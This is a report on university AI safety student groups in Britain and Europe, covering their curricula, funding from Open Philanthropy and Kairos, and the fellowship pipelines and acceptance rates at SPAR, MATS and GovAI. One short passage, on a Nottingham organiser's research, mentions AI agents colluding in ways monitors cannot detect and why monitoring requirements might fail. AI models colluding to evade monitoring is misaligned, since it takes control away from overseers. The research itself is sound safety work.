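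Imperial College London, University College London (UCL) and King's College London have general AI societies but no documented safety groups. Imperial College Union's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* listed 683 members for Imperial's AI society and promised workshops and panels with industry leaders. Watts's *Perfect forum*, an article in Imperial's magazine, reports that members use the society to meet entrepreneurs and engineers. Shafi Maahe, one of the chairs, stood for election promising a hackathon for AI agents, a start-up incubator and partnerships with companies including OpenAI, Mistral and Rothschild & Co.

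The organisers of the UCL AI Society come a little closer to the subject, since they promote the safe and ethical use of AI and want members to discuss its limitations. But safe use depends mostly on the user, while the other groups' idea of AI safety is mostly about how companies build and test AI systems.

King's is the hardest case to explain by location. It is close to government, almost next door to LSE, and has a large law school. It also has STAI CDT, a centre that has trained doctoral students in safe and trusted AI since 2019 and whose members commented on regulation around the time of the UK AI Safety Summit. Yet the King's AI Society focuses on business, offering prompt engineering competitions, consulting projects with start-ups and talks from industry. London's AI companies are as easy to reach as its ministries, and they are probably more willing to sponsor a student hackathon.

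### Contacts with the UK AI Security Institute

There is no sign that any of the four societies has worked with UK AISI or a government department. Their web pages are short advertisements and might not mention a single visit, but organisers would probably publicise a regular partnership, as Maahe did with his companies.

The government's links with London's universities are mostly with senior people. UK AISI supports academics, including two at Imperial College London who are working on confidential and certified ways of running AI models. The college's *Imperial AI Policy Fellowship Programme* pairs senior civil servants with academic mentors for a research project, but it does not include meetings with the student society there.

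A student who wants to work with someone from the institute has a better chance through a research fellowship. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists UK AISI among its mentors' employers, along with Google DeepMind and GovAI. Fellows work full time on technical safety, governance, technical governance, or AI and biology, and receive a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. Pivotal has accepted an 18-year-old computer science undergraduate, but it wants fellows of any age to be ready to do research.

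Pivotal's fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that opened in September 2023. In its funding appeal on Manifund, the office's team listed the British government's supportive environment among London's advantages. Being near government therefore seems to have helped London attract professional safety organisations. None of this required a student club in London. Students can join that community as individuals, and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub even offered to pay Londoners' train fares to its introductory course.

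Student groups outside London have clearer links with the institute. On 1 November 2024 the group at Harvard co-hosted a talk with Kwamina Orleans-Pobee on the institute's role, according to Harvard Law School's *Understanding Frontier AI Systems* (2024). In Cambridge, CAISH's *Membership Application* says that some past members now work at the institute. Both groups had already taught people about AI safety, so they had a larger audience for such a speaker and more former members for the institute to hire than a general AI society has, even one close to Whitehall.

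### Nottingham's two streams

Nottingham's student group, the Nottingham AI Safety Initiative (NAISI), gives governance the same standing as technical work, with a separate fellowship and organiser for each. In spring 2026 the governance fellowship was called the Frontier AI Governance Fellowship. NAISI draws its technical sessions partly from ARENA and BlueDot Impact's alignment course, and its governance sessions from BlueDot's governance course and other material. It has no strict prerequisites and recruits people interested in technical research, policy or ethics.

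Lloyd Rhodes Brandon co-founded the group and leads its governance stream. He is also taking a part-time master's degree in policy research at Nottingham, focused on catastrophic risk from AI. He writes that he has taught courses on governing the most advanced AI, run several events and convinced several people to pursue careers in AI safety, but he gives no numbers for the courses. The group has faculty advisers and belongs to the students' union. He mentions no help from government.

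His own research is partly technical. He studies how AI agents might collude in ways that nobody can monitor, and what could prevent it. This work is close to technical governance, and he is well placed to explain to policy students why a rule requiring companies to monitor their systems might fail.

The website of Bristol's group, BAISC, is almost a copy of Nottingham's, with the same headings and nearly the same wording. But it names only one organiser and credits only ARENA and the BlueDot alignment course. Bristol's group could have found the governance course just as easily, so the most likely reason for the difference is that Nottingham had someone who wanted to teach it. However, Bristol's page has no date, and the group may have been at an earlier stage.

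Student groups in Cardiff and Durham, both far from London, also cover policy. AI Safety Cardiff University includes British, American, European and Chinese policy in the same talks and discussions as interpretability, biosecurity and AI law. Durham AI Safety runs an introductory programme that needs no technical background, as well as reading groups on alignment or policy led by doctoral students who specialise in those subjects. Its team includes one doctoral researcher in interpretability and one in law. None of these groups has published attendance figures, so it is unclear how many people chose policy.

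### Brussels without a student group

Gergő Gáspár wrote in *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, a post probably from 2024, that to his knowledge the city had no university AI safety groups. He was co-director of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which connects researchers and organisers across the continent. Its founders had given the need to deal with local issues such as the EU AI Act as one reason for a specifically European body.

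Brussels had several think tanks that, in Gergő's view, did good work on AI safety, but he wrote that the senior people in the city were too busy with that work to run courses for newcomers. The think tanks had therefore not taken on the role of a student group, and there is no record of a Brussels fellowship that did.

His own plans prioritised professionals over students. He thought that both the safety community and the EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing the most capable models, were short of senior people. He estimated that a paid organiser could introduce hundreds of professionals a year to AI safety and help start university groups through citywide publicity.

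Being near government also made Gergő cautious. He considered the risks of starting a group much higher in Brussels than in other cities because of its importance to AI policy. He asked for criticism of the plan, including from people who thought the whole idea would do harm. He left it to the think tanks to ask people at the European Parliament for meetings. A clumsy student event in Brussels might annoy officials whom the think tanks were trying to persuade, while one in Nottingham would do little damage. The founder at George Washington did not have this worry about a student group in Washington.

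It is unclear whether anyone started the Brussels organisation. Leuven, a university city close by, has no documented student safety group either.

Leiden University has a campus for students of public administration and international affairs in The Hague, where the Dutch government sits. Leiden University (2024) invited students there to a staff-organised roundtable on the challenges of governing AI, held jointly with the Hague Center for Digital Governance. Leiden also has a student network on AI, founded by honours students in data science and AI. One of its first meetings discussed a question of university policy, not government policy: how to run exams now that students can use generative AI, according to Leiden University's *New AI Student Network is brimming with ideas about studying and testing* (2025).

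Paris, Berlin and Zurich all have safety groups, but little is known about them beyond their entries in Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*. AI Safety Paris covers both alignment and governance, and Sorbonne University has a student group with no website. AI Safety Berlin is a citywide network that usually meets monthly for talks. The Zurich group, at the technical university ETH, runs courses, seminars and research projects. The entries, each only a sentence or two long, do not mention the EU AI Act or give any sign that being in a national capital led the Paris or Berlin group to specialise in policy.

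### Groningen's law students

The best-documented student work on the EU AI Act took place in Groningen, in the Netherlands, about 300 kilometres from Brussels. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) started in spring 2023 with the standard alignment curriculum, as most groups did then. In June it held two meetings, the first with 16 places, on what the Act might mean and which other governance tools could reduce the risks from AI. The European Parliament voted on its version of the Act between the two meetings.

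The group had a governance course by the following academic year. AISIG's *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened* advertised it alongside the technical one. Each course lasted eight weeks and took about four hours a week.

In 2024–25 the organisers replaced both with a single course from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and taught it to a technical and a governance cohort. AISIG's *Courses* explains that most of the students had either a technical or a legal background. The technical cohort had extra sessions on subjects such as interpretability and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). The governance cohort spent more time on case studies of regulatory, legal and social problems. Each cohort still learned some of the other's subject, and students could choose either one regardless of their degree.

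This division is less sharp than Harvard's, where the two fellowships have different syllabuses. It also addresses the George Washington founder's concern that members there learned policy without the technology. Only a little over 40 students took the group's courses in the two years before this change, about as many as Georgia Tech's policy fellowship alone accepted in 2025–26.

Six of the 16 people AISIG names on its team were studying law, including all four with governance in their titles. Willem Drapers, one of the two governance leads, was researching the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The head of education, whose job covered both technical and governance topics, was also a law student.

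The university was a good place to find such people, because it teaches technology law to undergraduates and postgraduates. STeP, a law research group there, worked with AISIG on a February 2024 session about the surveillance of workers and the European law that protects them. A STeP researcher also organised a university event on the Act, where one panel discussed who is liable when a hospital's AI goes wrong, according to the University of Groningen's *AI Act makes Europe forerunner yet there are plenty of concerns too*.

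The Act probably influenced the student group mainly through these law students and researchers, who had reason to study a European law wherever they lived. Rules made in Brussels also apply in Groningen, and a Dutch law student can read the Act as easily there as in Brussels.

Because it had so many lawyers, the group took a broader view of governance than Harvard's group does. Luke Arbuthnot, the other governance lead, was mainly concerned with mass surveillance. The organisers described global catastrophic risks as a key priority for the time being, but they also wanted to address discrimination, misinformation and other present harms. In a long account of the history and connections of their main funder, Open Philanthropy, they noted that it cared more about the most advanced systems. They concluded that they were free to set their own priorities because the grant required only a short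 written report.

Their hackathons were also fairly balanced. Of the six they advertised between May 2023 and March 2025, three were technical, on reliability, security evaluations and the inner workings of models. Two were about policy and democracy, and the sixth, a weekend on women in AI safety, was open to researchers, developers and policy enthusiasts.

### Five Dutch universities

The Netherlands has enough groups in a small area to compare distance with the subjects each university teaches. The table gives approximate straight-line distances. The Rotterdam entry covers the AI work of Positive Impact Society Erasmus, which has several interests.

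| City | Distance from Brussels | University's strengths | Governance in the group's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilburg | 95 km | Law, economics and social sciences | Main focus |
| Rotterdam | 120 km | Economics, business, law and medicine | Main focus of its AI work |
| Delft | 130 km | Engineering | Half of one week in a five-week course |
| Amsterdam | 175 km | Most subjects, including AI | A course of its own, alongside a technical one |
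| Groningen | 300 km | Most subjects, including technology law | A cohort of its own in 2024–25 |

Tilburg and Rotterdam are the closest to Brussels and do the most on governance. Delft is less than 15 kilometres from Rotterdam and even closer to The Hague, but its students barely studied governance. The difference between Rotterdam and Delft is much easier to explain by what their universities teach than by their distance from Brussels or The Hague.

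Delft's group began in a computer science setting. In spring 2023, Delta's *Humans of TU Delft* interviewed Jan Wehner, one of the group's five organisers and a master's student in computer science. The group was then about four months old and had 20 to 30 active members. Wehner worried most about how hard it is to give AI good goals. At one of its first two hackathons, the group asked participants to devise safety tests for AI systems. The task was an engineering problem, though a regulator might also find such tests useful.

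The course that Delft AI Safety Initiative advertised for autumn 2024 covered governance in its fifth and last week, alongside interpretability. Each week had two hours of reading and an hour and a half of discussion, so governance got less than two hours in total if the organisers split the week evenly. The AI Act had become law by then, and Dutch officials nearby were preparing to apply it.

The Tilburg AI Safety Initiative describes itself as mainly focused on governance. Tilburg's law school has about 4,000 students and lists law, technology and society among its research fields (Law Schools Global League's *Tilburg University*). An economist at the university leads a €3 million EU-funded project to find out whether European AI laws work and to give regulators AI tools for monitoring them (Univers' *Large-scale study on the effectiveness of European AI legislation*). There is no record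 of the student group's members joining that project, or of what the group teaches, so the only evidence of its focus on governance is its own description.

AI Safety Amsterdam has offered BlueDot's technical and governance courses side by side, but its research leans technical. A small team of master's students does interpretability research under a supervisor, and the group advertises no equivalent governance team. The groups at Georgia Tech and Columbia had the same imbalance. One of the Amsterdam group's founders, Leonard Bereska, was a doctoral student in AI, according to the university newspaper Folia.

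The group in Gothenburg, Sweden, is at Chalmers University of Technology. Chalmers has no law faculty, but the group offered a governance course as well as an alignment course in spring 2024. According to AI Safety Gothenburg's *AI Safety courses*, more than 20 groups around the world were hosting the two courses together. Experts had already chosen the readings, so the organisers in Gothenburg could teach governance without a lawyer to write the syllabus.

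## Shared curricula, funders and jobs

Like Gothenburg's organisers, most groups borrow their readings from other sources. They also rely on a few funders and send their keenest members to the same research programmes, so some of the patterns that recur across campuses came from outside the groups.

### Two courses and their copies

Richard Ngo's alignment curriculum spread quickly because it took little work to run. It came with a guide for facilitators, and an effective altruism group in Cambridge taught it online, so a student too busy to lead a reading group could advertise the online version instead. BlueDot Impact now runs the courses that grew out of this curriculum and Cambridge's governance curriculum. The groups at Georgia Tech, Northwestern, Nottingham and Amsterdam have drawn on them.

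Harvard's organisers changed the alignment course more than most groups did. They settled on eight weekly two-hour meetings, at which participants did the reading instead of doing it beforehand. Other groups then copied this format, and Columbia's group also copied Harvard's advertisement.

In early 2024, the *Technical AI Safety Fellowship* at Harvard's AISST listed four topics: interpretability, learning from human feedback, goal misgeneralisation, and eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its training gives it no reason to. A year later, the *Technical Fellowship* at Columbia's CAIAC listed the same four in the same order. Both groups promised dinner and no work outside meetings, asked for the same background in machine learning, and described their facilitators in the same words. AISST's fellowship is older, so CAIAC probably copied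 from it.

Columbia's organisers did rewrite the admission rules. Only Columbia students can join during term because campus security keeps outsiders away. The summer session is remote and open to professionals and students from other universities. The organisers also left out Harvard's explanation that the technical fellowship does not discuss governance.

The policy fellowships match too. In spring 2026, CAIAC was still advertising the four questions that AISST had used a year earlier, though AISST had since replaced two of them. Governance readings go out of date faster than technical ones. A session on export controls needs rewriting whenever the US government changes the rules, while an article on specification gaming can stay useful for years. Borrowing a policy syllabus therefore saves organisers less work than borrowing a technical one, unless they are willing to teach outdated material.

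Some of Columbia's description of its own students also came from Harvard. Both groups say, in identical words, that past policy fellows have had backgrounds in public policy, law, political science and various technical fields. That may be true of both, but a sentence written about Harvard is weak evidence that a club named after AI alignment attracts law students at Columbia. This weakens the case that Columbia doesn't need a separate policy club.

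### Who pays, and for what

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has funded groups in the US and the UK. Besides the grant that Harvard and MIT shared, it recommended $612,470 for the MIT group's office and running costs. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub received £164,884 for events, fellowships, retreats and salaries, according to the funder.

Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions differ in emphasis. It described MIT's members as students conducting research, mentioned only AI safety for Cambridge, and included policy in the Berkeley group's work. The descriptions are a sentence or two long and probably follow what the groups wrote about themselves. CBAI, the parent organisation of the Harvard and MIT groups, supports both technical and policy fellowships, according to its fundraising page, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. The MIT group's decision to teach one mixed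 course therefore looks like its own.

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups and handed most of the funding to Kairos. It said it still thought student groups were extremely valuable, and that organisers needed more active support than it had given them. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $886,285 for Kairos to advise and mentor AI safety groups, according to its *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*.

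Kairos promised to fund groups at about the same level as before and to apply similar standards. Through Pathfinder, a new group first gets $500, then more according to a budget that its organisers draft with a mentor. Experienced organisers can apply for funding without mentoring. Effective altruism groups have to apply to another funder.

Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* invites organisers of AI security and AI welfare groups as well as technical and policy groups. Applicants must have a strong interest in AI safety and be able to explain its main concerns to a beginner. A policy club that deals only with ethics or legal careers, like the society at LSE, would probably struggle to meet that requirement, while the George Washington group met it. Kairos therefore selects for concern about AI risks, whatever subject a group teaches.

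In autumn 2025, Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to a profile Kairos posted on a jobs site. By 2026 it had more than 100 fellows a semester, up from 15 early on. Kairos does not break down either figure by technical and policy groups, and the many groups that teach both would be hard to classify.

The 65 autumn fellows came from 51 universities, so at least 37 of those universities had only one. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) recommends that all of a group's main organisers apply, each with a separate form, but few groups can have had all of them accepted. In a group with a technical lead and a policy lead, usually only one of them would have had a mentor. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* lists METR, Redwood Research, RAND and the American government's AI testing body among the mentors' past employers, so a policy organiser could have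 found a suitable mentor.

Kairos announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years, more than fifty times the earlier grant. The money will fund research programmes, workshops and an incubator for new organisations as well as student groups. Kairos plans to hire a team for student groups, pay regional organisers who each serve several campuses, and start groups at more leading universities. Regional organisers could help with governance in particular, because a group like Northwestern's, which turned people away for lack of facilitators, might share a policy teacher with nearby groups.

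Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving's staff for substantially shaping its new strategy, so the funder's opinions reach the campuses. But the strategy gives priority to generalists, meaning people who run programmes, organisations and events, and favours neither technical nor policy research.

Funders have also backed training outside the groups in both subjects. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $461,069 for an organisation that runs a fellowship in European technology policy and $100,000 for a Berkeley bootcamp on attacking AI systems to find their faults. There is little sign in any of this that funders told student groups to prefer technical work.

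### The next step for technical and policy students

A technical fellow has a clear series of next steps. In April 2026, Kairos described the usual route in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*: a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then SPAR, then MATS, then a job as a junior researcher. SPAR is a part-time research programme and MATS is a full-time one.

Policy students have no equivalent of ARENA's practical training, but they can join the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which includes policy projects despite its name. After deliberately raising the share of policy projects, SPAR offered more than 30 in autumn 2025, out of over 80 projects in total. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects, about 58 on alignment, evaluations and control and about 45 on policy and governance. Policy made up about a third of projects in both rounds, compared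 with a quarter of fellowship places at Georgia Tech.

SPAR is remote, lasts three months and takes undergraduates, so it is the most realistic next step for a student who has just finished a reading group. It has also become much harder to get into. Kairos said applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and it expected to accept well over 500 of the 6,000. If it accepts 600, one applicant in ten will get in. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, so a serious applicant's chances are probably better than that.

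MATS has published the best data on how the two kinds of applicant fare. Applicants for summer 2026 could choose several tracks. MATS scored their materials centrally, and those with high enough scores then applied to individual mentors, who chose the applicants they wanted. The counts in the table come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

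| Track | Applicants | Reached the mentors | Offers | Offers as share of applicants | Offers as share of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% | 17% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% | 16% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% | 13% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% | 8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% | 9% |
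| Everyone | 2,203 | 804 | 126 | 5.7% | 16% |

About 45% of policy applicants passed the central scoring and reached the mentors, compared with 38% of empirical applicants, but they were then half as likely to get an offer. A shortage of policy mentors would explain the lower offer rate. MATS has long been short of them, and after its winter 2023–24 round it was still planning to start supporting governance mentors and to reduce the dominance of interpretability. The central scoring may also have been more lenient with policy applicants, since MATS judged them by different criteria.

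Applicants could tick more than one track, so someone who ticked both policy and empirical work and got a place with an interpretability mentor counts as an offer in both rows. The 17 offers are therefore an upper limit on places in policy and strategy. More than half of the policy applicants had also ticked technical governance.

MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) examines what mentors valued in policy and governance applicants. MATS rated these applicants on research skills and on analytical communication, which replaced technical skill. In random pairs of one applicant ranked by a mentor and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher research score 79% of the time and the higher communication score 66% of the time. A writing test did barely better than chance, at 53%, though only 82 people took it. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research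 scores.

This is a problem for student groups because policy fellowships like those at Harvard and Columbia promise fellows that they will have no work outside meetings. Fellows finish knowing the debates well but have no research to put in an application. Barkett's section at Columbia, where fellows wrote research proposals, and George Washington's writing fellowship prepared the people who finished them better for this kind of selection, though only five finished the one at George Washington.

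Rejection is weak evidence that a student is unsuited to the work. MATS found that application materials explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated its fellows.

### Pay and eligibility

Pay is similar in the two fields. Fellows in the summer 2026 round of MATS received $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing. GovAI paid $18,000 for three months in Washington, plus travel support, a desk and weekday lunches, according to its *DC Fellowship 2025/26* (2025). For winter 2027, MATS offers every fellow $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical tracks and up to $8,000 in the others. The difference in computing budgets reflects the cost of running experiments, so a funder that spent equally on both subjects could train more policy students.

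The programmes differ more in eligibility than in pay. MATS's *Summer 2026* invites applications from people of any nationality who will be 18 by the start, and requires no previous experience of AI safety. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States. GovAI's Washington fellowship takes only people who already have the right to work in the United States. It does not require a degree, but GovAI expects the most promising candidates to have done graduate study, research or relevant professional work. A foreign undergraduate at Georgia Tech could therefore apply to MATS but usually not to GovAI's Washington fellowship.

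*2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists 28 fellows. Ten are senior fellows, including a retired army officer, a British diplomat and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO. Only three of the other 18 appear to be undergraduates, two studying computer science and one studying mathematics and political science. According to their biographies, 11 of the 18 have a degree or a job in computing, mathematics or engineering.

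One of the three undergraduates, Rocio Perales Valdes, is co-director of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative and leads its policy work. She researches interpretability and previously studied legislation on deepfakes. Another, Maximus Rafla, had already held a research fellowship at CBAI and worked on a policy project at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. So students can move from student groups and their parent organisations into a policy fellowship, at least if they also have technical training.

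Horizon's placements are closer to a job than to research training, and Kairos counts Horizon among seven programmes for people who are not researchers. These programmes produce around 300 fellows a year, but they include Pathfinder and schemes for journalists and company founders, so Horizon and Talos, its counterpart for European policy, account for only part of that total. Kairos expected about 20 research fellowships, including the policy ones at GovAI and IAPS, to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026.

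An organiser can therefore point technical members to a sequence of programmes, most of them open to undergraduates, though each rejects most applicants. Policy and technical members have roughly the same chance of finding a suitable SPAR project. After SPAR, policy members compete with lawyers, civil servants and doctoral students, and the Cambridge ERA fellowship is no easier to get into.

### What employers are short of

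Kairos based its April essay on two years of running training programmes and about 30 conversations with senior people at AI safety organisations. Its main finding is that employers struggle most to fill jobs outside research. A research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of people, of whom at most five have the commitment, knowledge of the field and competence the job needs.

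Kairos does not name the organisations. It was launching a residency for generalists when it published these figures, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for an online event, repeats the figures in almost the same words and adds no independent evidence.

Kairos also argues that hundreds of applicants may not include anyone suitable to manage a research programme, because that person has to know the field well enough to spot opportunities, whereas professionals from outside the field can do an organisation's accounts or legal work. Kairos has rarely seen research fellowships produce generalists as a by-product, because these programmes tend to turn people with open minds about their careers into researchers.

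University groups are one of the few places where students can practise building up the field, since organisers recruit, budget and manage volunteers. Yet the great majority of Pathfinder fellows intend to become researchers. Kairos estimates that Pathfinder and a few places in another fellowship together lead to only five to ten people a year taking field-building jobs.

Much less is known about policy employers, who publish little about their vacancies. The limited evidence suggests that they most want people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy, and people with political experience. A student group can help its members gain technical and policy knowledge but can give them little political experience.

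### Where to send a good student

The best argument for technical training is that it keeps more options open. Most of the junior IAPS fellows have a technical background, and a student who has only read about policy cannot easily get into the empirical track at MATS. But the three undergraduates at IAPS had also worked on policy before they applied. Technical training alone probably would not have been enough, and at a club with no governance programme, they would have had to get that experience elsewhere.

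Technical students also have more fellowship places to apply for, with 107 offers in the empirical track and at most 17 in policy and strategy. However, if 2,000 or more fellows finish each year, and Kairos is right that only a few thousand researchers work in the field, many fellows will not find research jobs unless the field grows very quickly.

The argument for governance starts from Kairos's belief that there are now more good technical and policy ideas than governments and companies have the will or organisation to carry out. Kairos also sees smaller returns from extra researchers, especially those outside the top tenth, and thinks that AI may take over safety research before most other work. An organiser could reasonably conclude that the next good student should work in Congress instead of a laboratory.

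But this argument supports only some kinds of governance work. Kairos says policy researchers, like technical ones, are easier to find than generalists. A fellowship that teaches students to write policy papers therefore trains people Kairos considers less scarce, while one that sends them to work for a legislator, run a campaign or organise a conference comes closer to filling the shortage. Kairos claims only that generalists are harder to find, not that they matter more than researchers.

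The other objection to governance work is that it takes too long, as the founder at George Washington argued about government careers. Kairos once had a similar worry about all students. It used to estimate that the best people in its programmes took one to three years to start having an effect, but now puts the figure at five to nine months, because more of them are leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. Some have canvassed for candidates who care about the issue, which doesn't require building a career first. The estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top 10% at SPAR and the top 30% at Pathfinder. It also measures how soon they begin useful work, while the founder was worried about how long students would take to reach a post with decision-making power.
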